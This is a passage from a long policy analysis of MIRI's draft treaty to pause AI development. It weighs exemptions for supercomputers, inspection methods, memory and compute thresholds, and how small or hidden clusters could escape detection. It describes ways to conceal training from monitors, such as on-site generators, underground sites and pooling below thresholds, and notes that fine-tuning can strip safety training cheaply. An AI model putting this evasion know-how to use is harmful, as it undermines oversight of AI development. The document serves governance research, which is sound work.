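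The draft by Scher and colleagues permits and encourages research on climate modelling and other specific applications, and it allows a presumption of approval for safe runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP. However, runs above 10^22 FLOP may use only AI methods on a whitelist approved by the international body, while much of the progress in AI forecasting comes from trying new network designs. A weather researcher with a new idea would have to keep the run small or wait for the method to be approved. The authorities would have some reason to be cautious, because a more efficient way to train a weather model may also work for language models.

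AI weather models also make it impractical to exempt only machines that run nothing but simulations. Like language models, they use low-precision matrix multiplication and regular exchanges of data among all the chips. But they learn from reconstructed weather, which is produced by a physics model that combines a forecast with millions of observations. A centre that improves its forecasts will want to run both AI models and simulations on one machine, perhaps on the same day.

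### Job checks, caps and preserves

If a purpose exemption is too loose, the next option is to declare the machine, leave it in place and check the larger jobs. Inspectors could use the training limits to decide which jobs are too small to matter. At the speed MIRI assumes, one H100 needs about 2,800 hours to reach 10^22 FLOP, so inspectors could ignore any project that used fewer H100-hours than that. The whole of Alps would use that many in about 16 minutes. Inspectors would have to add up a project's jobs, because researchers can stop a training run, save the model and resume the next day.

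This test would exempt students, small grants and most trial runs, but inspectors would still have a lot to examine because many serious simulation projects use hundreds of thousands of GPU-hours. For the remaining projects, the centre would declare the program, the input data and the expected output before work began. Public centres already collect much of this when they award computing time, so the extra work would fall mainly on inspectors.

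A limit on each training run works better than a cap on the share of a scientific machine's time spent on training, though a cap would be simpler to state. If a government promised that no more than ten percent of Alps's time would go to training, that would allow 36.5 days a year. A run of 10^24 FLOP takes a little over two days on Alps, so the cap would leave room for about 16 banned runs. Preventing even one such run within a year would require a cap of about 0.6 percent on Alps and 0.14 percent on El Capitan. Either cap works out at 64 H100-equivalents, which would end large training at the centre but also restrict its AI weather research. Any fixed percentage would also allow more training on a larger machine.

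The draft lets the international body restrict how chips operate, which could amount to a technical cap. Slowing the links between chips might suit a rendering farm, but it would severely slow a supercomputer, because simulations also need fast links. The draft also mentions limiting numerical precision to separate AI from other work, which would suit scientific machines better.

If engineers could force every chip to use only 64-bit numbers, an H100 would train at about a fifteenth of its 16-bit speed, and Alps would need about 32 days instead of two to perform 10^24 operations. AMD's chips are better at 64-bit arithmetic. An MI300A would keep about an eighth of its 16-bit speed, so El Capitan would need only four days. The restriction would give inspectors more time to notice a training run, but it wouldn't make the largest machines safe to exempt, and it would slow down the many scientific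 programs that now use 32-bit numbers.

It may also be impossible with current chips. The April 2026 paper *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* concludes that proposals like this depend on mechanisms that don't yet exist to the standard a treaty would need. It lists on-chip metering of computation, cryptographic proof that a training run obeyed the rules, hardware enforcement, and ways to verify work while keeping it private. William Fithian, one of the people behind the hardwired pause, told Nautilus that he expects tools for showing that a chip isn't training to take some time to become reliable.

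The hardwired pause offers a fourth treatment, internationally governed "scientific preserves" for declared research. Fithian and his co-authors say in Mint only that these could be possible with adequate cooperation. They leave open who would pay, which countries would host the machines, and who would choose among competing projects. Partial models include ECMWF, which is an intergovernmental organisation, and JUPITER, which belongs to a joint undertaking of the European Union and participating states. In both cases, though, the members are mostly friendly governments that didn't need to check each other for hidden AI projects.

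Preserves would suit training better than simulation. A group that wanted to train a successor to GraphCast could send its data to a preserve, and the other members could watch the run. MeteoSwiss would gain nothing by sending its daily forecast abroad. But the hardwired pause would also stop production of chips like those in Alps, and centres replace their machines about every five years. Unless manufacturers kept making chips that were good at 64-bit arithmetic and poor at training, simulations would end up in the preserves as well. Centres could also avoid this by returning to ordinary processors. LineShine delivers about 52 billion operations per second for each watt on the main benchmark, compared with 61 billion for El Capitan, so the switch would increase electricity use, but not prohibitively. Rewriting programs that scientists have spent years adapting to GPUs might cost more than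 the extra electricity.

The best of these treatments for unclassified machines is to declare them, leave them in place and check large jobs. This would have caught Apertus before training started, and it would let forecasts continue. The draft should drop relocation for smaller public machines with complete records, and it should accept spare parts in bulk. It should also protect forecasts from the clause on switching off chips. Otherwise, a dispute over one research project on Alps could stop the national weather forecast. Inspectors could confine the forecast to a separate group of nodes and let it run while they settled the dispute.

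### Showing that a machine only ran simulations

Job records show who ran each job, how many chips it used, and when it started and ended. They don't show what the program did, and a user can call a training run "ocean_test". The records can still help find chip time that nobody has accounted for, but the accounts would have to be very exact.

Lux has just over 500 nodes, each a server with eight GPUs, which gives about 4.4 million node-hours a year. Its published allocation is 3.5 million. The other fifth presumably covers maintenance, testing and idle time, as it would at any centre, but it would be enough for about 30 runs of 10^24 FLOP. On El Capitan, a single banned run would take 1/700 of a year. An annual summary would not show it, so inspectors would need a continuous log for each chip.

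Nvidia's monitoring software can log the share of time each GPU spends on 64-bit, 32-bit and 16-bit arithmetic. A month of heavy 64-bit work with little 16-bit work would be good evidence of simulation. Network traffic measurements would add to that evidence, because exchanges between neighbouring patches look different from bursts that involve every chip. However, the owner controls the monitoring software and could falsify its output. Readings from independent meters on the power supply and network cables would be harder to falsify but would give less information about what the program was calculating.

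Inspectors could also repeat some of the work. They would pick a job at random, restart the same program from one of its saved states and compare the results after a short time. In weather models, tiny rounding differences grow until two forecasts disagree, so these tests would have to be short and use the same type of chip and the same settings as the original run. A match would show that the declared simulation was real, but inspectors would also have to time the job to show that it needed all the chips the centre had booked for it.

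The outputs give a rough check on that. Simulations produce large files of temperatures, pressures or particle positions, and weather services publish forecasts on a timetable. Inspectors who knew how long each forecast took could estimate how much computing time was left for other work. Training also produces files, because developers save copies of the model along the way. The larger Apertus model takes up about 140 GB, while GraphCast would fit on a CD, so the size of saved models would help to distinguish language models from weather models.

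All of this together still wouldn't prove that a determined government had trained nothing. It would probably be enough for a university centre with hundreds of outside users, where a secret run would delay other people's jobs for days, but it gets weaker as the number of users falls.

### Nodes that mix two kinds of processor

Scher and colleagues compare the draft's aim of keeping AI chips apart from unrelated computers to an arms control precedent, the 1991 START I treaty, which kept long-range missiles away from space-launch sites. Rockets that carry satellites look much like rockets that carry warheads, so inspections are easier when only one kind is present.

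Scientific supercomputers can't be divided in this way. Nvidia's GH200, the chip in Alps and JUPITER, joins a 72-core CPU to a GPU in a single module. AMD's MI300A integrates the two more closely, in one package with shared memory. Simulations pass data between the CPU and GPU, and many centres also have nodes without GPUs that share the same storage and network. The wording probably allows the CPUs inside each module, because they support the GPU. The wording is much less clear about a neighbouring hall of ordinary servers that prepares weather observations for the GPUs.

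Separating those servers would slow every job at a centre and help inspectors little, since they would still have to work out what the GPUs were doing. Exempting existing scientific centres from the separation clause would be one of the smallest concessions a treaty could make. Inspectors would still lose something, because ordinary processors can do some training, as LineShine's results suggest. Inspectors should therefore count those processors in the register.

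### Weapons laboratories

El Capitan is the largest machine in the table and the hardest to inspect. The US National Nuclear Security Administration uses it to simulate nuclear weapons, which the country stopped testing with explosions in 1992. The programs and their results are among the government's most closely guarded secrets. Under the draft, American and Chinese inspectors would help check that the chips at every declared site were doing permitted work. It is hard to imagine an American administration letting Chinese inspectors into that building, or China opening a comparable one to American inspectors.

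To allow for this, the draft would let sensitive sites have more automated checks, fewer foreign visitors and stricter security for those who came. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that militaries may want no monitoring at all, but insist that someone would still have to verify that the machines weren't doing dangerous AI work. They don't explain how anyone could verify this if the owner refused to reveal anything about the calculations.

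Nuclear safeguards address a similar problem. States without nuclear weapons may build nuclear-powered submarines, but navies don't want inspectors to learn about their reactor designs. Paragraph 14 of INFCIRC/153, the model inspection agreement, lets a state withdraw nuclear material from inspection for a military use that the Non-Proliferation Treaty doesn't ban. The state must declare that it will not use the material for explosives and keep the IAEA informed of the material's total amount and composition. As far as possible, the state and the agency must also agree on the period or circumstances in which inspections will stop. Inspections resume when the material returns to peaceful use. The agency consents only to the timing, procedures and reporting, and has no right to approve the military activity or learn its secrets.

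A similar clause for supercomputers would let a government keep its simulations secret but not the machine's existence. The United States would declare 45,000 MI300As at Livermore, promise not to train AI models on them and give the dates of their classified work. Inspectors could examine the machine before that work began and track the country's total. This would at least stop a government from hiding an unlimited number of chips by calling them secret.

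An exemption for scientific supercomputers could be easier to abuse than paragraph 14. Critics have long regarded paragraph 14 as a loophole, because the fuel for one submarine could hold enough highly enriched uranium for several bombs. By 2025 no state had completed an arrangement under it, although Brazil and Australia had begun talks with the IAEA about theirs. A navy that wanted to divert the fuel would have to take it out of a reactor and process it, which takes time and might be noticed. The operators of El Capitan could switch from simulating warheads to training language models between one job and the next, and could complete a banned run within 13 hours, or nearly 700 such runs in a year.

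Checks at the perimeter wouldn't help much. Under the 1987 treaty that banned intermediate-range missiles, inspectors could stay outside a former missile factory and weigh, and sometimes X-ray, the vehicles leaving it. Those checks suited objects as large as missiles, but a language model with 70 billion parameters fits on a memory stick. The text needed to train it fits on a few hard drives, so cutting a classified network off from the internet doesn't prevent training either.

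The United States and China might settle for equal allowances of classified computing capacity, with the chips counted before they entered classified sites. They could lower the risk over time by building new weapons supercomputers from processors that are poor at low-precision arithmetic. Each country would still have to rely on its intelligence services and on whistleblowers inside the other's laboratories. Scher and colleagues worry that different rules for different sites could look unfair, and a classified allowance would certainly raise that concern, because Switzerland would have to let inspectors monitor its Alps supercomputer while the United States kept them out of a machine four times its size.

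## Whether exempt hardware stays harmless

Gamers, laboratories and other owners of small sets of AI chips would be exempt because their hardware is too slow to produce a dangerous AI system in a useful time. The usual evidence is that 16 H100s would need two years to reach 10^24 FLOP. This supports the exemption only if the 16 chips aren't combined with others, dangerous systems keep needing far more computing than 10^24 FLOP, and people who never train a large model can't do serious harm with a small machine.

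In *The Closing Window* (2026), Peter Barnett, who co-wrote MIRI's draft, similarly argues that training limits work only while advanced models need large, monitored clusters and while any model trained below the limit stays harmless. He lists several developments that could undermine one or both conditions.

### Pooling

MIRI's draft forbids exempt owners from pooling their chips. If two owners with 12 H100s each train one model together, their chips count as a single cluster of 24, even if the connection between them is slow.

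This ban is clear but hard to enforce, because each set is legal on its own. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) points out that if inspectors found one set, its owner could deny being part of anything larger. Rahman's *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026), also from MIRI, finds that training spread over sets below the line could exceed the limits. The two-year estimate therefore holds for a single exempt set but not for all the exempt sets in a country combined.

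*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* relays a more general objection from Mueller, who argues that AI compute is "just distributed computing". Governments could therefore control it only by controlling all distributed computing, which he considers unrealistic at best. The paper calls this the strongest sceptical position in the literature, and warns that large training runs could become physically undetectable within a decade if distributed training keeps scaling. It also reports that nobody knows whether such training can keep up with the frontier. Even if it can't, it could still break the limits in MIRI's draft, which bans runs far smaller than those at the frontier. But the draft requires less control than Mueller assumes. Inspectors don't have to see every connection between computers if a hidden network large enough to matter would need so many sites and technicians that somebody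 would probably report it.

The ban would also affect people with good reasons to pool their chips. Suppose three hospitals with eight H100s each want to train a shared model to read scans. To keep patient records on site, each trains on its own records and sends the others only the changes to the model's parameters. Each hospital is exempt, but their combined 24 H100s exceed the limit, so the draft would make them move the chips. A joint project that registered in advance and stayed below 10^22 FLOP, which 24 H100s would take about five days to reach, could reasonably keep its hardware where it is.

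### The memory limit

In April 2026 MIRI announced that it was adding the 1,280 GB memory limit to its definition of a covered cluster, in response to the danger of pooling. It expects the change to force anyone training in secret to use many more sites, which would make discovery more likely.

The draft applies the limit to "accelerator memory", but MIRI's announcement also describes it as a limit on "high-bandwidth memory", which usually means the stacked memory in data-centre chips. Gaming cards, workstation cards and small desktop machines use other types. If only high-bandwidth memory counted, the limit would not cover the RTX Pro 5500 workstation cards that Chinese companies have been ordering by the million. "Accelerator memory" covers those cards, but it may also cover desktop computers and laptops in which the main processor and the graphics processor share memory.

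| Machine | Memory | Number needed to exceed 1,280 GB |
|---|---|---|
| Apple Mac Studio, largest 2025 version | 512 GB, shared | 3 |
| Nvidia DGX Spark, a small desktop computer for AI work | 128 GB, shared | 11 |
| RTX Pro 5500 | 84 GB | 16 |
| Laptop with 16 GB of shared memory | 16 GB | 81 |

Three Mac Studios could easily belong to one small film studio. Eleven DGX Sparks are about as fast as one and a half H100s, so a laboratory that gave one to each of 11 students would exceed the threshold despite having less than a tenth of the permitted speed. A school with 81 laptops would exceed it too if regulators treated the laptops' processors as AI chips. The draft's definition includes neural processing units (NPUs), small AI circuits found in most new laptops.

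MIRI surely doesn't want to inspect schools, and the draft leaves the precise definition of an AI chip to an unwritten annex. One solution is to count a chip's memory only if the chip is at least a tenth as fast as an H100. That would exclude laptops and probably Mac Studios, but include recent high-end gaming cards, workstation cards and the DGX Spark. The rule would still cause problems for the 11 students, but not for owners of ordinary computers.

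### How long a fixed line lasts

To give constant protection, the line has to fall as fast as the computing needed for a given level of ability. If that falls by a factor of *r* each year, the line after *t* years would be 16 ÷ r^t H100-equivalents. An RTX 5090 is about 0.42 H100-equivalents, so the time until a single card reaches the line is:

t = ln(16 ÷ 0.42) ÷ ln(r) ≈ 3.64 ÷ ln(r)

The result depends almost entirely on *r*, and estimates of *r* vary widely. Scher and colleagues use a 3-fold yearly fall, which comes from a 2024 study of language models released up to 2023. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a range of roughly 2- to 6-fold. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combined many tests into a single scale to compare models that had never been evaluated on the same test. Its estimates were higher than earlier ones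 but broadly consistent with them. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) puts its result at about 6-fold.

MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gives a higher figure, 16- to 60-fold a year. It measures how quickly later developers can match an ability others have already reached, and includes the training that follows the first, largest stage. The estimate comes from fitting a line through the models of 2023 to 2025 that used the least computing for their ability. A reader objected that it was too high, because developers increasingly tune models to do well on the tests and some test questions end up in the training data. The post's author accepted that these were important limitations. The reader also objected that recent models are more likely to have had reasoning training, which teaches them to work through a problem at length before answering. The author doubted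 that this was a flaw, since such training might count as algorithmic progress, but acknowledged that the extra computing these models use when they answer might make the comparison unfair. Catch-up is still the right thing to measure here, because the owner of 16 H100s would be following the leading companies and could learn from everything they had published.

There is also evidence that small owners benefit much less than these figures suggest. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) finds that many improvements help only in large training runs, so companies with more computing power have gained more. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) calculates that, of a 6,930-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023, only about 2.6-fold didn't depend on scale, or about 9 percent a year.

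| Yearly fall in computing needed | Basis | Line after one year, in H100-equivalents | Time until one RTX 5090 reaches the line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.09-fold | Gains that don't depend on scale | 14.7 | about 40 years |
| 3-fold | Figure in MIRI's draft | 5.3 | 3.3 years |
| 6-fold | Epoch AI's later estimate | 2.7 | 2 years |
| 16-fold | MIRI's catch-up estimate, low end | 1 | 1.3 years |
| 60-fold | MIRI's catch-up estimate, high end | 0.27 | 11 months |

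The 40-year figure is probably far too optimistic. An exempt owner who ran 16 H100s for two years would perform about three times as many operations as OpenAI used to train GPT-3 in 2020, and many of the scale-dependent improvements help at that size. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* suggests that most of what researchers call algorithmic progress might be due to better data. That may also help small owners, who can download a good dataset as easily as a large company can. Epoch AI warns, however, that different statistical assumptions could change some of the estimates by almost a factor of ten.

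The table shows how fast the line would have to fall to keep protection constant, but not when a gaming card would become dangerous. That depends on how much computing a dangerous system needs today, which nobody knows. Suppose it needs 5 × 10^26 FLOP, the size of the largest training runs in late 2025. That is 500 times what 16 H100s can do in two years. If the requirement fell 3-fold a year, the gap would close in 5.7 years. At 6-fold it would take 3.5 years, and at 60-fold about 18 months. A line at 16 H100s could therefore stay safe for several years without any change, or for only about as long as the treaty took to negotiate.

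Progress may also come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computing needed 7.2-fold, or about two years' progress at the usual rate. Governments could respond to a steady fall by reviewing the exemption threshold every year, but they might learn of a sudden jump only after somebody had used it. Barnett considers a failure to track existing chips difficult to reverse, and continued algorithmic progress almost impossible to reverse. Unlike a hidden server, which police can seize, a training method can't be withdrawn once thousands of people have read about it.

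### Running models that others trained

An exempt owner can run a capable AI without training one. Some developers publish their models' weights, the parameters that training produced, for anyone to download. OpenAI did this in 2025 with gpt-oss-120B, which took about 5 × 10^24 FLOP to train, five times the level at which MIRI's draft would ban a training run. The model takes up about 60 GB when stored as 4-bit numbers, so it fits on one H100.

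According to Barnett, the top open models of 2026, such as Kimi from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, each have around 1 TB of weights. An exempt owner may have up to 1,280 GB of memory, so one exempt cluster could hold an entire model. The memory limit was meant to restrict training and does little to prevent this. Even halving it would not help much, because owners can store a model's weights at lower precision, usually with only a modest loss of quality.

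Scher and colleagues counted between 50 and 100 models trained with more than 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025. They thought it was infeasible to stop people from using the ones already released but feasible to stop large modifications, so the draft bans more than 10^23 FLOP of further training.

That cap does not prevent light modification. Further training below 10^22 FLOP needs no approval, and 16 H100s can do that much in a week. By the usual rule of six operations per parameter per token, this is enough to train a 70-billion-parameter model on about 24 billion tokens of new text. Fine-tuning a model for a particular task, or removing the safety training that makes it refuse dangerous requests, typically takes a tiny fraction of that.

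So the exemption is harmless only if the models in circulation are harmless, even after somebody has modified them. MIRI's team believed this was true when they wrote the draft, judging that, as of August 2025, running existing models didn't obviously help much in building superintelligence. A year later, Barnett's plan would still allow people to run existing systems, on the grounds that these were not catastrophically dangerous. He defines "catastrophically dangerous" broadly, to include models that could substantially help to develop a dangerous successor and models that somebody could modify to do so.

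If a developer released a model like that, Barnett thinks governments would have to monitor even the small clusters that could run it, which might be prohibitively difficult. Deleting the model wouldn't solve the problem, because a 1 TB file fits on a cheap portable drive and no government could prove to another that every copy was gone. The problem would also get worse even if nobody released a better model. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* cites an estimate, based on the falling prices of open models, that the computing needed to run a model with a given score on a test of advanced science questions falls about 3.2-fold a year, with a wide margin of error of 1.5- to 6.8-fold.

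One argument for exempting small owners is that they can run only a few copies of a large model at once, while a company with 100,000 chips can run thousands. Models also produce better results when they work longer on a problem, and Barnett notes that if reaching dangerous levels this way took a great deal of computing, only large clusters could do it, and inspectors would already be watching those. This is a good argument about automated AI research, which would probably need many copies working in parallel, but it is much weaker for harms that need only one good answer, such as help planning a cyberattack.

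Lowering the hardware threshold would be a poor response to either kind of harm, because a smaller model that fits on one gaming card could still give a harmful answer. Governments that want to exempt small machines would do better to stop developers from releasing models that are too dangerous for anyone to run privately. They would have to start before an agreement takes effect, since limiting training doesn't remove weights that people have already downloaded.

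### Restricting research so that the line can stay

MIRI proposes to keep the threshold at 16 by stopping training methods from improving. Its draft would restrict research on better ways to train general-purpose AI, on distributed training that could be done outside monitored facilities, and on designing or making more efficient AI chips. The international body would classify this research as either "controlled", which governments would have to monitor, or "banned", which no member could fund, publish, teach or host. Research on particular applications would remain legal as long as it didn't advance general abilities.

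To check this, American and Chinese officials would interview people who had worked on restricted topics. The international body could also track where they work and place auditors inside high-risk organisations. Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because the field is small. They estimate that the top AI companies have about 5,000 researchers, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical to the most advanced work, and that about 70,000 people attend the leading conferences.

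One objection is that restricting research to keep exempt hardware harmless moves the burden from hardware owners to researchers. A gamer could keep an RTX 5090 partly because a graduate student elsewhere wasn't allowed to publish a more efficient way to train a language model. The gamer gives up almost nothing, while the student may have to give up a career and explain each new job to two governments, possibly neither of them the student's own.

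The draft would also burden people whom the hardware exemption seems to protect. Its limits on training start at 10^22 FLOP, but its research restrictions have no minimum size. A university group with eight H100s could keep them and train small models without approval, but it might commit a crime by using them to test a new training method for general-purpose models. Most academic AI projects use eight GPUs or fewer, so many researchers who could keep their machines would be unable to do the work they bought them for.

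Gamers might eventually be affected too, because the draft restricts the design of faster AI chips and its definition of AI chips includes GPUs. Scher and colleagues also suggest that research into consumer hardware that trains AI efficiently might have to be restricted if it threatened verification. Owners could keep the cards they had, but the next generation might be no better at AI work, or might never appear.

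There are legal obstacles too. Scher and colleagues cite the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which made information about nuclear weapons secret from the moment anyone produced it. Courts have still not settled whether the US constitution allows this for research by private citizens. The best-known test was a 1979 case over a magazine article on how hydrogen bombs work, but the government dropped it before the Supreme Court could rule.

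MIRI's best reply is that the ban would restrict the work of a few tens of thousands of specialists, whereas without it governments might eventually have to monitor hundreds of millions of home computers. This is convincing if the restrictions work and stay that narrow. But Scher and colleagues estimate that millions or tens of millions of people have at least basic technical knowledge of AI, and a government trying to find every possible violator would have to look well beyond the leading companies.

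A narrower ban might be enough if important discoveries require a lot of computing. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* describes a review by a University of Chicago team, which found that researchers couldn't develop the largest past advances on small models and then scale them up, because developing and validating those advances took large amounts of computing. If so, monitoring large clusters alone would slow research, and governments could leave most student projects alone.

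The transformer's history is a reason to doubt that exempt hardware will stay harmless. The Google researchers who introduced the design in 2017 trained their largest model in three and a half days on a single machine with eight GPUs. By rated 16-bit speed, the eight together were less than a fifth as fast as one H100. The researchers had access to far more computing for earlier experiments, and it took much larger models to show how valuable the design was. But a discovery of that importance could appear on hardware that every proposal would exempt. Scher and colleagues concede that a few people with ordinary hardware might develop an alternative to today's methods without anyone noticing.

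AI systems that do research could weaken the ban further. Barnett expects restrictions on human researchers to be far less effective if AI can automate their work. An open model that could do this work on 16 H100s would be the worst case for an exemption, because its owner would have no staff to interview and inspectors would have no routine right to see the machine.

Scher and colleagues would use the monitored runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP to detect progress made despite the ban, and adjust the limits if necessary. This would work for developers who declared their runs and improved gradually, but someone with a banned method would have a strong incentive to keep the run below 10^22 FLOP or leave it undeclared.

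## The cost of enforcing a lower line

If training methods keep improving, governments will eventually want a line below 16 H100-equivalents. Each cut would cover more owners, and the newly covered ones would have less hardware and be harder to find. Two servers in a cupboard may leave no evidence except an invoice, whereas governments can trace a large data centre through satellite images, electricity records, purchase contracts and the people who built it.

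### What gives a cluster away

MIRI's notes rate clusters of 100,000 chips as easy to find and clusters of fewer than 100 as potentially quite difficult. Koopmanschap and Barten attribute this rapid rise in difficulty to cooling. Almost all the electricity a chip uses turns into heat, so cooling equipment mainly distinguishes a data centre from other buildings, and that equipment becomes more ordinary as the site shrinks. The last row of this table is an estimate based on the same reasoning.

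| H100-equivalents | Continuous power | Cooling | What else looks like this |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | Very few buildings of the same size |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers on a roof or a concrete pad | Hospitals, hotels, supermarkets |
| 100 | 100 kW | A few outdoor air-conditioning units | 43 percent of US commercial buildings have units of this kind |
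| 16 | 20 kW (estimate) | Room air conditioning | A small shop |

A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents fits in about 2,000 square metres. In the United States, only 3 percent of commercial buildings up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, so a row of cooling towers beside a small building looks odd. A site with 100 H100-equivalents fits in a 12-metre shipping container.

Purchase records can reveal smaller clusters than satellites can, but they show who owns chips more reliably than where the chips are. Epoch AI, which tracks AI hardware from public sources, could trace 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that owned them, but had located the facilities for only 15 percent. Suppliers of other equipment can also help, because data centres need many specialised components besides chips, as *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), by Mauricio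 Baker and colleagues, points out. They are less help in finding a pair of servers, which needs hardly any of these components.

Large sites also need researchers, electricians and cooling technicians, any of whom might report the site. A cluster of 16 chips may have only one administrator, who may also be the owner.

The November draft by Scher and colleagues rates 11 methods of finding chips at each cluster size. Satellites and power monitoring get no rating at 100 H100-equivalents or below. For domestic authorities looking for clusters of 16, the top-rated methods are compulsory reporting, payments to owners who hand chips in, sting operations and black-market monitoring. No method has a rating for a single H100, and the draft lists the time needed to register such owners as "Never".

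### Where detection from outside fails

Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that facilities are mostly detectable down to about 10,000 H100-equivalents if nobody is trying to hide them, and that detection gets much harder below that. They base the figure mainly on researcher Joshua Clymer's satellite-image classifier, which recognised every data centre above 10 MW in his sample and missed the four smaller ones, which ranged from 0.5 to 3.2 MW. An H100 uses roughly 1 kW including its share of the rest of the server, so 10 MW corresponds to about 10,000 chips.

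Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that the threshold rests on a single open-research analysis, and four missed sites are a small basis for it. Intelligence agencies may do better with classified sensors, but the number of ordinary buildings they must rule out still rises steeply as the threshold falls. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate that 335 to 1,325 data centres of all kinds worldwide are above 10 MW, and 10,000 to 30,000 are above 0.1 MW.

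More efficient chips will probably raise the detection point. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha*, a profile of one large site in Nebraska, estimates that the site held 199,000 H100-equivalents on 237 MW in September 2026 and projects 904,000 on 395 MW in 2028. Power per H100-equivalent would fall from about 1.2 kW to 0.44 kW. At the later ratio, a 10 MW site would hold about 23,000 H100-equivalents, so a cluster of 10,000 would no longer stand out.

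Concealment makes clusters of every size harder to find. An owner can generate electricity on site, which keeps the site out of the utility's records, or put the chips underground. Baker and colleagues add that inspectors would struggle to find underwater sites, or any hidden site with strong security. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that hidden facilities of 10,000 or even 100,000 H100-equivalents can't be ruled out with full confidence, though they think the larger size would be difficult to hide. They also use production figures to estimate that about a million chips remain unaccounted for after subtracting those that investigators could probably trace, which gives a rough upper bound on the size of the largest hidden cluster.

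### Two servers and 20 kilowatts

MIRI's line of 16 is about 600 times below the detection point. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), by Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart, puts the power needed for 5,000 H100s at about 6 MW, or 1.2 kW each:

16 × 1.2 kW ≈ 19 kW

Nvidia rates its server with eight H100s at up to 10.2 kW, so two would draw about 20 kW at full load, roughly the average consumption of 16 American homes. Two home chargers for electric cars or six modern bitcoin-mining machines can draw as much while running. A small grocery shop with refrigerators probably uses about as much electricity over a year. Two large household air conditioners could remove the servers' heat.

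An analyst with detailed meter readings might notice that the servers' load hardly changes between noon and midnight. But refrigerators, telephone exchanges and mining machines also draw steady power, so if a utility reported every customer with a steady 20 kW load, most of the customers police visited would be shops. The owner could also avoid the meter by using a generator of the size that some American households keep for power cuts.

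The authorities would have to use domestic law to require owners to report, sales records to find the ones who don't, and informants to find anything the records miss. These are the normal tools of tax collection, and they can work quite well where the government wants them to.

### Two governments that distrust each other

Foreign intelligence can't check most enforcement of a lower line. The United States might see a new Chinese site with 50,000 chips, but it would have to take China's word that police in Chengdu had looked for clusters of 20. China would have the same problem with searches in Ohio. Scher and colleagues give compulsory reporting their top rating for international verification even at 16 H100-equivalents. That seems too generous, because the reports would come from the government that the other side suspects.

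Outside estimates of a country's chips are also too coarse to show that small clusters are missing. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* puts China's supply at 1.8 to 4.8 million H100-equivalents, including computing that Chinese companies rent over the cloud. The difference is equivalent to about 190,000 clusters of 16 H100s. In April 2026, an accounting correction to Epoch AI's ownership data removed about a million H100-equivalents from a single category of owners, according to its *Changelog*.

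Challenge inspections would help if a government knew where to look, but at the draft's limit of 20 a year, checking 1,000 suspicious buildings in one country would take 50 years.

A government that wanted to cheat would have little reason to use clusters of 17. It could put 5,000 H100s in one building, below the size that satellites reliably detect, and reach the banned level of 10^24 FLOP in under two and a half days. Lowering the line from 1,000 to 16 would not make that building easier to detect. The lower line is mainly useful against companies, criminals and careless institutions, and only in countries that enforce it.

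A lower line could even make distrust worse. Suppose American intelligence learned of an undeclared cluster of 40 chips in Shenzhen. The cluster would be legal and probably unimportant if the line were 1,000 chips, but a breach if it were 16. The Americans would then have to decide whether a university had ignored a form or whether they had found part of a hidden network. Supporters of the lower line could reply that without it the Americans would have no grounds to ask. Governments could sensibly treat small breaches as a domestic matter unless several were connected, but the draft has no such rule.

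### Who each line would cover

Nobody publishes a count of AI chip owners, so the numbers below are estimates. They start from Koopmanschap and Barten's report that 4.5 million chips in Epoch AI's data are not linked to a major company, about 1.1 million of them in China. Treating each chip as one H100-equivalent and dividing 4.5 million by the line gives the most owners the line could cover, since it assumes each holds just enough chips to be covered.

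The real number must be much lower, since some owners hold far more. Scher and colleagues assume that cluster sizes follow a Pareto distribution, in which small clusters greatly outnumber large ones. A simple version puts the same number of chips in clusters of 1 to 10 as in clusters of 10 to 100, and so on up to 100,000:

4.5 million ÷ ln(100,000) ≈ 390,000

owners above the line ≈ 390,000 ÷ line

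| Line (H100-equivalents) | Examples of owners just above it | Owners (rough estimate) | Ceiling (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | Big AI companies, the largest national supercomputers | Under 100 | 450 |
| 1,000 | Mid-sized cloud companies, smaller national centres | 400 | 4,500 |
| 100 | Large university clusters | 4,000 | 45,000 |
| 16 | Hospitals, university departments, a café with 48 RTX 4090s | 24,000 | 280,000 |
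| 8 | A research group with a second eight-GPU server | 49,000 | 560,000 |
| 1 | Anybody with two H100s or three RTX 4090s | 390,000 | 4.5 million |
| 0.4 | Every owner of an RTX 5090 | Around a million or more | Unknown |

These figures could easily be wrong by a factor of three or more, and all but the last row leave out people who own only gaming cards. For the last row, Valve's Steam hardware survey reports the share of players with each card, not the number of owners. Valve put Steam's monthly users at 132 million in 2021, so if one in 200 had a card as fast as the RTX 5090 (an assumption, not a survey result), that would be 660,000 people. Nvidia's gaming business took in about $11 billion in its 2025 financial year. If a tenth of that came from $2,000 cards, Nvidia would have sold about 550,000 of them that year.

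On the rough estimate, lowering the line from 10,000 to 16 would bring in about 2.5 million H100-equivalents from 24,000 owners, an average of about 100 each. Lowering it further, to 8, would double the number of owners but add only 270,000 H100-equivalents, 1.3 percent of the world's stock. If it fell from 8 to 1, the average new owner would have two to three H100-equivalents.

The International Atomic Energy Agency monitors a little over 700 declared nuclear facilities. A team that visited one chip owner every working day could see about 220 a year, so checking every owner annually would take about 110 teams at a line of 16, 220 at 8 and almost 1,800 at 1. National police and regulators could supply the teams, but many visits would be to owners with a few chips and no interest in secret AI.

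### Chip smuggling as a test

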